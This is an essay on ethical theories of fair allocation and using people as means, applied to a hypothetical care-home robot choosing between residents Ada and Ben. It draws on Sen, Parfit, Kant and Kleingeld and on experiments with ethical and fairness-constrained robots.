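Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, explains when maximising total welfare leads to equality and when it does not. If a cake is divided among people who each gain less from every further slice, the total is highest when one more slice would benefit each of them equally. Otherwise, moving some cake from one person to another would raise the total. If everyone gets the same welfare from the same amount of cake, they also end up equally well off. Sen calls this "egalitarianism by serendipity" because the equality is a by-product of maximising the total.

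But people can get different amounts of welfare from the same income. Sen imagines a disabled person who gets half as much welfare from any given income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A utilitarian would give the pleasure-wizard more money, so the disabled person would be "doubly worse off", with less income and less welfare from any given amount of it.

Maximising total welfare can greatly increase inequality for a small gain. Suppose a robot has sixty minutes to divide between two residents. The first resident's welfare is proportional to the square root of the minutes she gets, and the second always gets half as much welfare from the same time. Total welfare is highest when the first gets 48 minutes and the second gets 12. This split leaves the first resident four times as well off as the second, whereas an equal split would leave her twice as well off. The total is only about 5% higher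 than it would be with an equal split.

Sen accepts that a disabled person may gain more than others from extra resources at the point where incomes are equal. Even a utilitarian would then give that person the larger share, as with Ben in the second version of the case. Sen objects that utilitarianism gives no reason to favour someone who is worse off and also gains less from extra resources, like Ben in the first version.

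Utilitarians such as R. M. Hare and John Harsanyi think the theory already treats people equally, because a point of Ben's welfare counts as much as a point of Ada's. Sen replies that this is only one kind of equality. When people differ, counting their gains equally can conflict with caring equally about how well each person's life goes overall. Sen does not need to claim that the worse-off person must always take priority, because giving any weight to how badly off Ben is already departs from the utilitarian formula.

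To avoid this result, a designer who thinks Ben's sessions matter as much as Ada's could raise the score for each of Ben's from 2 to 3. But if 2 was an honest estimate of how much a session helps Ben, 3 overstates the benefit. Sen points out that such a scale makes utilitarianism hard to dispute only by leaving it with little content, since the designer now makes the moral judgement before adding up the scores. A designer who wants to favour Ben can do so more openly with weights or a guaranteed share.

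Robert Nozick's utility monster, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is an extreme case of the same feature. The monster gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose, so the total favours it even if it is not kind, badly off or in need of anything. If a new resident gained 10 points from every session and never tired of company, the robot would have to give him every session, and Ada, like Ben, would get none.

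A utilitarian can reply that utility monsters don't exist, and that intuitions about an impossible being are poor evidence. This is a fair reply for living humans, since people tire of things. It helps a robot's designers much less, because a robot acts on its measurements of welfare. If it judges welfare from smiles and laughter, a resident who laughs at everything will look like a utility monster whatever she feels.

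### A test on Ben

Maximising the total can also require the robot to use someone. Suppose the care home wants to try out a new way for the robot to lift people from bed. The trial would frighten and bruise Ben, taking him from 4 points to 0, but what the robot learned would make mornings easier for five other residents, who would gain 1 point each. The total would rise by 5 − 4 = 1, so act utilitarianism makes the trial a duty.

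Unlike giving Ada all six sessions, this plan needs Ben's body. Deontologists who forbid using a person merely as a means would object to that. For a utilitarian, Ben's part in the plan doesn't matter in itself, and his losing 4 points because of a test is as bad as his losing 4 because nobody visited him.

Small changes in the numbers can change the verdict. The gains and the loss cancel out if there are four beneficiaries instead of five, or if each of the five has only an 80% chance of benefiting. With fifty beneficiaries, the total would be +46, and a manufacturer with robots in many homes could easily find fifty. Jeremy would make a dangerous error in the original case by understating the loss, because its scale stops at −2 and cannot record a loss four times the size of another person's gain.

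The total also affects which resident the robot should test. If Ada would be humiliated and remember the trial for weeks, while Ben would forget it by lunchtime, testing Ben does less harm. But Ben might suffer more because he cannot understand what the robot is doing. Either way, the robot should choose the resident whom the test would hurt least, and sometimes that will be the one with the poorest memory.

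Some utilitarians accept the verdict. They point out that the five residents' discomfort is real too, and that unease about the test may come from picturing only Ben. The position is consistent, but few families would choose a care home whose robots followed it.

### Indirect effects, rules and two levels

Most defenders of utilitarianism deny that it recommends such things in practice. Their quickest defence is that the sum so far is incomplete, because other residents may become afraid of the robot, relatives may complain, and nurses may stop trusting it. If these effects together subtract more than 1 point from the total, the test is wrong after all. To justify dividing the sessions equally, they would have to subtract more than 3 points each morning, the difference between 38 and 35.

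But these harms to others arise only if somebody finds out, and Ben may be unable to report a painful test. So this defence gives the least protection to people who are least able to complain. It also gives an odd reason for sparing Ben, which is that hurting him would upset others. Kant similarly objected to cruelty to dogs because of its effect on how people treat each other.

*Rule utilitarianism* holds that an act is right if it follows the rules that would produce the most welfare if everyone, or nearly everyone, accepted them. This suits robots well because a program is already something like a rule. A manufacturer that lets one robot run harmful tests on residents who cannot object in effect lets thousands do it, and such a policy is hard to keep secret. A rule against these tests would probably produce more welfare than a rule allowing them whenever a robot calculates a small gain.

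The argument works less well for neglect. "Give each session to whoever gains most" is also a rule, and with the original numbers it beats "divide the sessions equally" by 3 points every morning in every home like this one. If robots regularly underestimate how much people with dementia gain, dividing the sessions equally could do better than relying on the robots' estimates. But once the designers know about the bias, they can correct the estimates instead, and Ben will still get no sessions if his corrected gain is below 3.

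Utilitarians have long disagreed about exceptions to rules. Even if a rule against harmful tests promotes welfare, adding an exception for tests that nobody would ever discover might promote it slightly more. A rule utilitarian who keeps adding such exceptions ends up with the same verdicts as an act utilitarian. One who refuses has to explain why the robot should follow a rule when breaking it would do more good, a practice J. J. C. Smart called rule worship. The best answer is probably that a robot cannot reliably tell when it has found a genuine exception.

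Hare builds on that answer in *Moral Thinking* (1981) by separating two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple, firmly held principles, such as not hurting the helpless, because they usually lack time and information and tend to favour themselves. At the critical level, with more time and better information, they use utilitarian reasoning to choose those principles and settle conflicts between them. For a care home, this suggests that the designers should do the critical thinking and the robot should follow the resulting principles without reconsidering them each time it helps a resident.

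Only some of Hare's reasons for relying on firm principles apply to robots. A robot need not favour itself, and it can calculate much faster than a person. But its information about Ben is poor and its program can contain errors, so firm principles are still safer than calculating afresh in each case. These principles would almost certainly rule out the lifting test. They would secure Ben a share of the sessions only if the designers' own totals favoured giving him one, and with the original numbers those totals favour Ada.

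### Winfield's rescue robots

Winfield and his colleagues have tested how well a robot can choose by predicted outcomes, though in a rescue task rather than a care task. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) starts with an imagined robot and a person walking towards a hole. The robot simulates four possible moves and scores the danger to itself and to the person from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal), with 4 for a gentle collision. The last column here is the sum of the two scores.

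| Robot's move | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | **8** |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The robot should move ahead and to the right, bumping into the person to keep her out of the hole. The rule that Winfield and colleagues propose chooses whatever is least dangerous for her, rather than minimising the sum of the two danger scores. If she is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot does what is safe for itself. The two methods give different answers if the only way to save her would destroy the robot, with scores of 10 for the robot and 4 for her. The sum is then 14, against 10 for standing still, so a robot that minimised the sum would let her fall, while one that followed the rule would save her. A utilitarian who thinks that robots feel nothing would count the robot's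 destruction only as a replacement cost, and would also save her.

The team ran the experiments with small wheeled robots called e-pucks. One robot, A, had a consequence engine and knew the position of a virtual hole in the floor. A second robot, H, stood in for the person. It could avoid obstacles but could not detect the hole, so it was the weaker agent in both skill and information. Every half second, the engine simulated about thirty possible moves up to ten seconds ahead. The scoring favoured moves towards A's own destination, but favoured moves towards a robot in danger more strongly. In every run, A headed H off by coming close enough to make it swerve.

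The team then added a second endangered robot, H2, at the same distance from the hole. Robohub's *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (2014) gives the results of 33 runs:

| Result | Runs |
|---|---|
| A saved both | 3 |
| A saved one | 16 |
| A saved neither | 14 |

Even in the runs where A saved neither robot, it had enough time to save one. It set off towards one, turned towards the other and reached neither in time. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, explains that the engine ran continuously, so A could change its decision every half second. It kept no record of what it had begun. When A succeeded, it was often because small differences in timing and position had put one robot visibly in danger before the other.

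Utilitarianism ranks saving both robots first, saving either one second, and saving neither last. The failure came from A's procedure, which scored one next move at a time and favoured moving towards an endangered robot over reaching one in time. A robot that compared whole plans would have ranked hesitating last. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015), in *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, say that sticking to the first decision would be "just as bad". That seems too harsh for this experiment, where it would probably have saved at least one robot in most runs, but a care robot that could never leave Ada when Ben fell would certainly be dangerous.

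A later humanoid robot followed a version of Asimov's laws. In *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) combine the predicted outcomes for the robot and the human into a single desirability score, and note that how the robot combines them determines which ethical rules it follows. In *Could we make a moral machine?*, Winfield reports a demonstration in which the still indecisive robot managed to save both of the others.

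All this concerns physical danger, which a simulator can predict fairly well. In *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, Dennis and Fisher (2018) doubt that simulation can show when a robot threatens someone's autonomy. Simulating how lonely Ben will be by noon would be no easier. Winfield wrote in 2025 that no ethical robots of this kind were in use outside laboratories. He explains in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* that he had also come to doubt they should be, because unscrupulous people could tamper with a robot's ethics.

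The team deliberately gave A no rule for choosing between H and H2, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics, not engineering. A later computer model shows that leaving the rule out does not make the choice neutral. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the engine so that a program could check every possible run on a small grid with two simulated humans. They proved that the engine would choose a move that let a human fall only if every other move did too. Yet one human never fell, while the other fell with a probability of about 72%. The robot always began by moving to the safe square nearest its own destination, and from there the hole lay between it and the human who was at risk.

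Nobody had decided that the second human mattered less. A care robot could produce the same pattern if Ada and Ben would gain equally from a session and it broke ties by going to the room nearest its charger. If that room was Ada's, Ben would lose every tie, but the total would be no lower.

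## Minimum shares and priority for the worse off

A designer who wants Ben to get some of the robot's time, even though the unweighted total favours Ada, can change the robot's rule in several ways. The robot can guarantee each resident a minimum share of the sessions. It can give more weight to gains for people who are badly off, as the priority view recommends. Or it can follow maximin, a rule that raises the welfare of the worst-off person as far as possible. The results below use the original numbers, in which a session is worth 3 points to Ada and 2 to Ben.

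| Rule | Sessions for Ada | Sessions for Ben | Ada ends at | Ben ends at | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 6 | 0 | 34 | 4 | 38 |
| At least one third each | 4 | 2 | 28 | 8 | 36 |
| Priority view, using square roots | 3 | 3 | 25 | 10 | 35 |
| Maximin | 0 | 6 | 16 | 16 | 32 |

### A guaranteed share

Under a minimum-share rule, the robot still maximises the total, but it considers only divisions that give everyone the guaranteed share. If that share is one third, Ben must get two sessions. Ada gets the other four because she gains more from each. Staff can count sessions to check that the robot follows the rule, which is useful when a resident's welfare is hard to read.

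The main objection is that the minimum is arbitrary, since nothing in the case favours one third over a quarter or a half. Counting sessions also ignores how much each one helps Ben. If he gained only half a point from each, two sessions would leave him at 5, and the robot would still have followed the rule.

One remedy is to tie the minimum to need. *The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026), a formal scheme for comparing measures of fairness, defines equity as each party getting at least what it needs, whatever the others get. *Multi-agent Multi-armed Bandits with Minimum Reward Guarantee Fairness* (2025) guarantees each party a minimum reward rather than a minimum number of turns. If the staff decided that Ben needs to reach 10 to have a tolerable morning, the robot would give him three sessions.

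But someone still has to choose the minimum of 10. Lumer objects to theories of basic needs because the point at which moral concern stops seems arbitrary. Once Ben reached 10, the robot would go back to maximising the total and give Ada every remaining session. If Ben needed 18, even all six sessions would not be enough, since they would take him only to 16. The robot would then need another rule for dividing the time when there is too little to reach the minimum.

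### The priority view

*Equality or Priority?* (Parfit, 1995) begins with an example from Thomas Nagel. A parent has one healthy child and one with a painful handicap. The family can move to a suburb, where the healthy child would flourish, or to a city, where the other child could get special treatment. Parfit sets the well-being of the healthy child and the other child at 25 and 9 in the suburb, and at 20 and 10 in the city. Total well-being is higher in the suburb (34 against 30), but Nagel thinks it is more urgent to help the second child, even though that child gains less.

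Parfit's Priority View explains this judgement: "Benefiting people matters more the worse off these people are." Unlike utilitarianism, the view gives badly off people a stronger claim even when they are harder to help, as Ben is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) gives the view a mathematical form. The value of an outcome is

V = g(*w*₁) + g(*w*₂) + … + g(*w*ₙ)

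where *w*ᵢ is the welfare of person *i*, and g is a curve that always rises but gets less steep as welfare increases. The square root is one such curve. Raising Ben from 4 to 6 adds √6 − √4 = 0.45 to the sum, while raising Ada from 16 to 19 adds √19 − √16 = 0.36. The first session therefore goes to Ben, although Ada would gain more welfare from it. If the robot allots the rest in the same way, the order is Ben, Ben, Ada, Ben, Ada, Ada, and each of them gets three.

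On the priority view, Ben's gains matter more because he is at 4, whatever Ada's level is. The view does not treat equality as valuable in itself. Parfit compares badly off people to people at high altitude, who find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down. The priority view simplifies the robot's task, since the robot can ignore any resident whose welfare its choice will not affect.

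The weak point of the priority view is the curve, which determines the answer in the care-home case. Parfit admits that the view leaves open how much priority to give the worse off, and Lumer lists the exact curve among the problems its supporters have yet to solve.

| Curve that the robot applies to each person's welfare | Sessions for Ben |
|---|---|
| Welfare to the power 0.8 | 0 |
| Welfare to the power 0.7 | 2 |
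| Square root (power 0.5) | 3 |
| Logarithm | 5 |
| Minus one over the square of welfare | 6 |

All five curves satisfy the definition, so a designer can adopt the priority view and still give Ben no sessions. The allocation also depends on where the scale's zero point is. If the home measured the same residents on a scale that put everyone 20 points higher, Ada would start at 36 and Ben at 24, and the square-root rule would give Ada all six sessions.

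It is also unclear whether priority should go to people who are worse off now or to people whose lives have gone worse as a whole, a distinction Parfit draws. If Ben had seventy happy years before his dementia and Ada had a miserable life until she moved into the home, the first view favours Ben and the second favours Ada. The encyclopedia's definition uses welfare over a whole life, but a robot's sensors can at best measure how well a resident is doing now.

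Animals raise a further problem, which the encyclopedia leaves to future research. Suppose the dog's welfare never rises above 3 on a scale that covers both species. The robot would then always have to give the dog's gains more weight than equal gains for Ben, simply because it is a dog. A designer could avoid this by measuring each creature against what is possible for its kind, but would then have to explain why the same standard should not apply to Ben, whose dementia limits what is possible for him.

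### Maximin and levelling down

Under maximin, the robot chooses the division in which the lowest level is highest. Ben has the lowest level until his sixth session brings him up to Ada's 16, so he gets all six. The rule needs no curve, and moving the zero point of the scale doesn't change the result.

But it puts no limit on how much others may have to give up. If Ben gained only a tenth of a point from each session, he would still get all six, rising from 4 to 4.6, while Ada would miss 18 points of welfare. In the same situation, Ada would miss 6 points under the one-third guarantee, and the square-root rule would give her every session.

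The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group in which everyone has a serious chronic illness and one man, who is slightly worse off than the rest, also has headaches. A pill can either stop his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Maximin favours treating the headaches, even if the pill could instead cure thousands of people.

Maximin leaves Ada and Ben equally well off, but equality is not its aim. *Telic* egalitarians, as Parfit calls them, think it is bad in itself that some people are worse off than others. Parfit's *levelling-down objection* is that, on this view, making better-off people worse off is good in one way even when nobody gains. For example, if half the population were blind, the view implies that blinding everyone else would be better in one way because it would remove an inequality, and Parfit finds this hard to believe.

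A care robot could level down even if its designers meant no harm. Suppose Ben sleeps all morning and stays at 4 points whatever the robot does. The gap between him and Ada is 30 points if the robot visits her six times and 12 if it stands idle, so a robot built to minimise the gap would stand idle.

Most egalitarians also value welfare, so they would say the robot should visit Ada. Parfit (2012) replies that this does not meet the objection, because their theory still counts the smaller gap as a reason to leave her alone. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* defends the egalitarian side and concludes that the objection is far less damaging than many have thought. An egalitarian can, for instance, accept that fairness has improved in one respect while everything else has got worse. Someone who instead holds that residents have a right to equal shares, whatever the total,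 can avoid the objection altogether, because such a right need not give anyone a reason to take things from Ada when that does not help Ben.

The priority view avoids it too, since any gain for Ada raises the sum. Plain maximin does less well because, while Ben sleeps, the lowest level is 4 whether or not the robot visits Ada, so the rule gives the robot no reason to move. A refined version called *leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on, which would send the robot to Ada.

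### A robot that has to learn who is skilled

These calculations assume that the robot already knows what a session is worth to each resident. Claure, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates*, consider a robot that has to learn this. In their example, a factory robot brings engine parts to two workers, one fast and experienced, the other slow and new, without knowing at first which is which.

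They treat the task as a *multi-armed bandit* problem. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a limited number of pulls between trying out machines and playing the one that seems best. In the robot's case each teammate is a machine, each turn is a pull, and the payout is what the teammate achieves in that turn. A standard solution is the *upper-confidence-bound* rule. Before each turn, the robot works out an index for every teammate *i*:

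index(*i*) = average score per turn so far + 2√(ln *T* / *n*ᵢ)

Here *T* is the number of turns in the whole task and *n*ᵢ is the number that teammate *i* has had. The next turn goes to whoever has the highest index. The second term is large for a teammate who has had few turns, so the robot rates people it knows little about more generously.

That benefit shrinks as evidence comes in. Suppose the stronger teammate scores an average of 0.6 a turn and the weaker one 0.4. The weaker teammate would get about 190 turns in a task of 1,000, but only about 940, or less than 1%, in a task of 100,000. The robot would by then be almost certain that he scores less, so it would learn little from giving him another turn. Claure and colleagues say the rule fails to ensure fairness because the "bad" arms will hardly be used again. If the weaker teammate later improved, the robot would be slow to notice.

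Their remedy is to reserve turns for each teammate. The designer sets a minimum rate *v*, and the robot divides the task into blocks of 1/*v* turns. Every teammate has one fixed turn in each block, and the upper-confidence-bound rule assigns the rest. With two teammates and a minimum of 25%, each block has four turns. The first goes to one teammate and the third to the other, whatever their scores, and the rule assigns the second and fourth. The stronger teammate can therefore get at most about 75% of the turns. With a minimum of 50%, every turn is reserved, and the two teammates alternate.

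In a second version, the robot follows the index with probability 1 − *Kv*, where *K* is the number of teammates, and otherwise picks a teammate at random, so each has at least a probability *v* of getting any given turn. An unlucky teammate might still wait a long time. The fixed schedule rules that out, which would matter to someone like Ben, who cannot ask when his turn will come. Designers can also set a different minimum for each person.

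Claure and colleagues proved that the robot's losses from not knowing who is best are close to those of the ordinary rule. However, they measure these losses against an ideal robot that must also give the reserved turns, so they leave out any reduction in the total caused by the guarantee itself. In the care home, a robot that knew all the numbers and gave Ben his guaranteed two sessions would have no loss by this measure, even though the guarantee would lower the total from 38 to 36.

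### The cooperative Tetris study

To see how people react to such a robot, Claure and colleagues recruited 290 people online and analysed the answers of 282. The participants played a version of Tetris in pairs, sharing one board and one team score. A game had 30 turns of seven blocks, and the algorithm, which the researchers described to players as a robot, decided who controlled the blocks in each turn. The pairs played with a minimum rate of 25%, 33% or 50%. Afterwards the researchers called the player with the better scores in each pair "strong" and the other "weak".

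The researchers expected weaker players to trust the system more when it guaranteed them more turns. The results partly supported this. Weaker players trusted the 33% version more than the 25% version (p = 0.037). They also trusted the 50% version more than the 25% version, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

The researchers also expected fairer versions to lower the team's score, since the stronger player would have fewer turns. But they found no significant difference, and the median score was higher with a higher minimum. Weaker players tended to score less per turn when they had fewer turns. They may have put in less effort, though the study did not test this.

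Fairness is a separate question from trust, and players' ratings of it did not differ significantly between the three versions. Some players thought it right that the better player got more turns, since the aim was a high team score. A gap appeared only in a comparison that the researchers made after seeing the data. In the 25% version, weaker players rated the fairness of their own share at 3.97 out of 7, and stronger players rated theirs at 4.82. The trust result comes from a single question about whether the system would distribute the blocks well.

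The study also had no version without a guarantee, because in pilot games a minimum of 0% had produced much the same division as 25%. This is unsurprising in a game of only thirty turns. When each player has had fifteen, the second term of the index is still about 0.95, which is large given that average scores run only from 0 to 1, so the robot has hardly begun to neglect anyone. The experiment shows how people respond to a larger or smaller guarantee, but not what a guarantee does for someone the robot would otherwise abandon.

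The robot maximised the score, and nobody measured whether a turn benefited a player. The weaker players lacked skill at Tetris, but they could follow the game and say what they thought of it. Ben might trust a robot that neglected him, or distrust one that treated him well because he did not recognise the good treatment. This is early evidence from an online game, and a care home would also need evidence about its residents' welfare.

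### Later experiments

Later studies show more clearly that people notice unequal help, but they offer little evidence about people who are weaker in ways other than skill. Claure (2024), in *Designing for Fairness in Human-Robot Interactions*, reviews further experiments and reports that unfair allocation by robots could cause tension within a team. People who got more from an intelligent machine also felt empowered over their teammates. In the care home, a robot that always went to Ada might change how she treats Ben.

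In *Dynamic Fairness Perceptions in Human-Robot Interaction* (Claure, Candon and colleagues, 2024), forty people each played a shooting game against a physical robot while a second physical robot, Nao, helped one side or the other. Nao divided its help equally in some rounds and favoured one player for half of the game in others. Participants rated the equal rounds 3.48 out of 5 for fairness on average and the unequal rounds about 1.6.

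People who received the extra help also tended to find it unfair, though somewhat less than those who lost out. Unequal help lowered moral trust in Nao, meaning trust in its integrity rather than its competence. But participants marked about 41% of the moral-trust items "not applicable" to a robot, compared with 5% of the items about performance, so it is doubtful how much the moral-trust scores mean.

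Their judgements also changed during play. When Nao became unfair halfway through a round, its rating fell from 3.28 in the middle to 1.82 at the end. A single questionnaire at the end of a month in a care home could miss such changes, and Ben might not remember the events it covered.

People who work alongside robots as equals seem to like an even division of work. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (Habibian and Losey, 2022) found that people preferred teams in which the robots and the human had equal numbers of subtasks or equal effort, even if this was less efficient. The preference is less clear when teammates differ in skill. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025), a simulated robot assigned cookie-decorating tasks in a virtual bakery. One version tried to use each teammate's abilities and preferences to the same extent.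 The researchers' formula predicted a fairness rating of 7 out of 7 for this version, but six participants rated it 3.33 on average. The most capable participants wanted more of the work they were best at.

Chang and colleagues then wrote an algorithm that weights efficiency at 0.7 and equity at 0.3. Seven participants rated its overall fairness at 5.00, against 4.86 for a purely efficient robot, and the teams decorated slightly fewer cookies with it. These samples are too small for statistical tests. All seven participants were the more capable member of their team. The weaker teammate was a computer program that they took for a person, so nobody in the weaker position gave an opinion.

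"Equity" here also has nearly the opposite meaning from the one in *The AR Fairness Metamodel*. Chang and colleagues take it from a theory of fair pay that says people's rewards should be proportional to their contributions. This standard may suit a bakery, but Ben contributes almost nothing to the care home, so a robot using it would have a reason to give him less.

### The cost of learning fairly, and who chooses the rule

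A learning robot can also treat people unfairly by experimenting on whoever comes first. If it tries ten activities to find the best, the first residents it visits will sit through most of the bad ones. Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury (2026) study this problem in *Price of Fairness in Bandits*, using a family of averages with an adjustable setting *p*. At *p* = 1 the robot maximises the ordinary average, and as *p* falls it gives more weight to the people who can expect the worst results. The measure matches the logarithm in the table of curves at *p* = 0 and the curve that gives Ben all six sessions at *p* = −2. As *p* falls without limit, it approaches maximin.

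They proved that strong priority for the worse off makes the unavoidable loss from having to learn grow faster as options are added. With the ordinary average, this loss grows with the square root of the number of options, so it doubles if the robot has forty activities to test instead of ten. At *p* = −2, it quadruples. No algorithm can remove this difference, although theirs comes close to the limit and earlier ones did not. A home that wants a very protective robot should therefore give it a short list of activities to try.

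This mathematics does not settle which rule a home should use. Ng (2026), in *Designing for Disagreement*, expects reasonable people to keep disagreeing about that and proposes a procedure for robots that run on language models. The organisation approves a short menu of rules, such as most urgent first, order of arrival, or extra weight for vulnerable people, and authorised staff choose one for each shift. When the robot makes someone wait, it states the rule it is following. That person can challenge the decision and ask for a member of staff, but cannot change the rule.

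Ng has not tested the proposal with users. It would at least make the designers' choice visible, so that relatives could ask why the robot uses one rule rather than another. But Ng acknowledges that some people will find it harder than others to make a challenge, and Ben is one of them. The robot would also keep a record of the requests it put off and the challenges it received. Ben makes no requests, so the record might not show a morning when the robot never went near him.

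## Using someone merely as a means

Minimum shares and the priority view protect Ben when the robot divides its time, but they don't stop it from using him. Suppose the home wants to run the lifting test that would take him from 4 points to 0. With the square-root curve, a 1-point gain for each of seventeen residents at Ada's starting level would justify the test. Many deontologists object that the test uses Ben merely as a means, and that extra beneficiaries cannot make up for that.

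### Kant's formula of humanity

Kant's *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785) gives several versions of the categorical imperative, which he considered the supreme principle of morality. One of them, the *formula of humanity*, requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Kleingeld explains in *How to Use Someone 'Merely as a Means'* that "humanity" here means the capacity for rational agency. Severe dementia might therefore put Ben outside the formula's scope, but we will assume here that it does not.

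The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* points out that customers use waiters to get food and waiters use customers to get tips, usually without wronging anyone. Kant's ban applies only to using people merely as means, but it is absolute, so a surgeon may not take an unwilling person's organs even to save five patients. People can obey the ban and still act wrongly, for instance by showing contempt for someone they are not using.

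Samuel Kerstein defines using a person as intentionally doing something to or with them for the sake of an end, and intending that their presence or participation will help bring it about. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to reach a falling child does not use the spectator, who is only in the way. Seating Ben at the card table to cheer Ada up is use on this definition too. *The Use of the Formula of Humanity* argues that if the formula covers only people whom one is using, it creates no positive duties to anyone else. Kleingeld replies that refusing to help violates the other half of the formula, which requires treating people as ends.

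Kant says little about when using someone becomes using them merely as a means. His example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not intend to keep. The lender "cannot possibly agree" to this treatment, Kant writes, and so cannot share the borrower's end. Most modern accounts start from this remark but differ on what kind of agreement it requires. Ben is a difficult case for them because he may nod at a proposal he does not understand.

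### Possible consent

Onora O'Neill argues that an agent uses someone merely as a means if that person *cannot* consent to the act, and that people can consent only if they could stop the act by refusing. Deceived people can't do this because they don't know what there is to refuse, and coerced people can't because refusing makes no difference. On this account, a care-home robot should let go of Ben's arm when he pulls it away.

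The condition is too broad, however. A jogger who has collapsed in a park cannot refuse resuscitation, yet a passer-by who gives it does nothing wrong. Similarly, Ben may be too confused on some mornings to accept or refuse a wash.

One repair is to blame only agents who themselves made the other person unable to consent. This clears the passer-by, but it also wrongly clears a man who assaults someone whom another person has drugged, a case given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The repair would also fail to protect Ben. Dementia took away his ability to consent, so nothing the robot did to him would count as using him merely as a means.

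For Korsgaard, whether someone can agree to an act depends on the nature of the act. Nobody can agree to a lie or to force, because these give the victim no chance to agree. Kleingeld objects that a very altruistic person could agree to give up his organs to save five others, so Korsgaard's account would not rule out taking organs from someone who refuses. The lifting test raises the same difficulty, since a healthy volunteer might well agree to it. Korsgaard's account rules out the robot holding Ben down, but it is much less clear that it rules out the test if he lies still and lets it happen.

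### Actual consent

Kleingeld's own account requires actual consent. An agent uses a person merely as a means if she uses him without making her use of him conditional, as a matter of moral principle, on his genuine consent to being used in that way for that end. Kleingeld imagines a genocidal dictator who forces people into dangerous medical experiments. One victim, a convinced utilitarian, is glad to take part, but the dictator still uses him merely as a means because she would have experimented on him without his consent.

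Genuine consent also requires that the person be mentally competent and understand what the use involves. If Ben does not meet that standard, the robot may not bring him to the card table for Ada's sake. It may still bring him for his own sake, because Kleingeld does not count helping people out of concern for them as using them.

In *Agents, Actions, and Mere Means* (2024), Kleingeld adds that rescuers may presume that an unconscious person consents to being saved, unless there is contrary evidence, such as a living will. But they may not presume her consent to their own projects. A man who revives a jogger to become famous may not post pictures of himself with his hands on her chest. Similarly, the robot could presume that Ben agrees to be fed, and perhaps to be taken to company he enjoys, but not that he agrees to entertain other residents. If he disliked cards all his life, the robot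 has little reason to presume even that he wants the outing.

Fahmy (2022), in *Never Merely as a Means*, finds it hard to see why the jogger is not used, since the rescuer's end is to save her and that requires her presence. Fahmy argues that a person uses someone merely as a means when the use violates a duty owed to them. Consent can release people from some duties, such as the duty to leave someone's property alone, but not from others. This account suits Ben better, because the duties that consent cannot waive protect him whether or not he can give or refuse consent. But it gives a programmer less guidance, since someone has to decide what the duties are before the robot can check whether it has violated one.

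A strict consent rule also has a drawback for Ben. Ada can agree to join a card game because the others need a fourth player. The robot could never ask this of Ben, though being useful may be one of the things he still enjoys. Paul Formosa has proposed an exception for people who lack the competence to consent. That would let Ben join the game for the others' sake, but it would also remove the rule's protection against other uses of him.

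### Parfit's and Kerstein's revisions

Parfit takes "merely" literally. On his rough definition, people use someone merely as a means if they use him and also regard him as a tool, ignoring his well-being and treating him in whatever way best serves their aims. A gangster may regard a barista this way and still do nothing wrong when he pays for his coffee. A robot programmed only to improve Ada's mood fits the definition in its treatment of Ben about as well as a machine can, even when it does him no harm.

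Parfit also considers whether a person *could rationally consent*, meaning that he would have sufficient reason to agree if the choice were his. This test still applies to Ben when he is confused, because he does not have to decide anything. But the reasons that count include benefits to strangers. In one of Parfit's examples, a bystander can save five people from a train by opening a trapdoor and dropping a pedestrian in front of it. The pedestrian has strong reasons to refuse, but he may also have sufficient reason to agree, because five people would live.

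By the same reasoning, Ben might have sufficient reason to accept the lifting test, since the others would together gain more than he lost. That comes close to the utilitarian verdict the formula was supposed to rule out. Parfit treated this result as a reason to reject Kant's principle. Kleingeld replies that the principle is not Kant's, because Kant never permits killing or theft on the grounds that the victim could rationally agree.

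Kerstein keeps the ban but no longer treats it as absolute. Using someone merely as a means is always a strong reason against an act, but other moral reasons can outweigh it. This avoids the conclusion that using one person this way is wrong even when it would save a million from a nuclear war. A robot following this account would need to know how much weight the ban has. Cheering Ada is presumably too small a benefit to outweigh it, but the account does not specify how large a benefit would be enough.

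The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses a test based on shared ends. Under this test, an agent merely uses a person if that person could not rationally pursue the agent's immediate end alongside some end of his own that he would not give up. The test can apply to Ben even if he is not competent to consent, because he only needs to want things. If he is determined to stay in the garden, he cannot share the end of cheering Ada at the card table. Competition is a problem for the test, because two players who both want to win cannot share each other's end, so even an honest game of cards seems to count as mere use.

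In *Consent and the Mere Means Principle*, Kahn argues that the search for a test is a mistake. Kant writes that the lender cannot *einstimmen*, a verb translators usually render as "agree" but which Kahn takes to be closer to "align". On this reading, whether an act uses someone merely as a means is a matter of judgement that depends on the agent's intentions, circumstances and culture. If Kahn is right, Kant does not give engineers necessary and sufficient conditions that they could write into a program.

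### Lindner and Bentzen's program

In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, Lindner and Bentzen (2018) set out formal conditions for when an act uses someone merely as a means. They claim only that their interpretation of Kant is precise enough to decide particular cases, not that it is the correct one. It requires that anyone an act treats as a means also benefit from the act's goals, but it leaves out consent. They built it into HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agent), a software library meant for machines such as care robots and self-driving cars. A designer describes a situation in a short file, and HERA checks whether the act is permissible.

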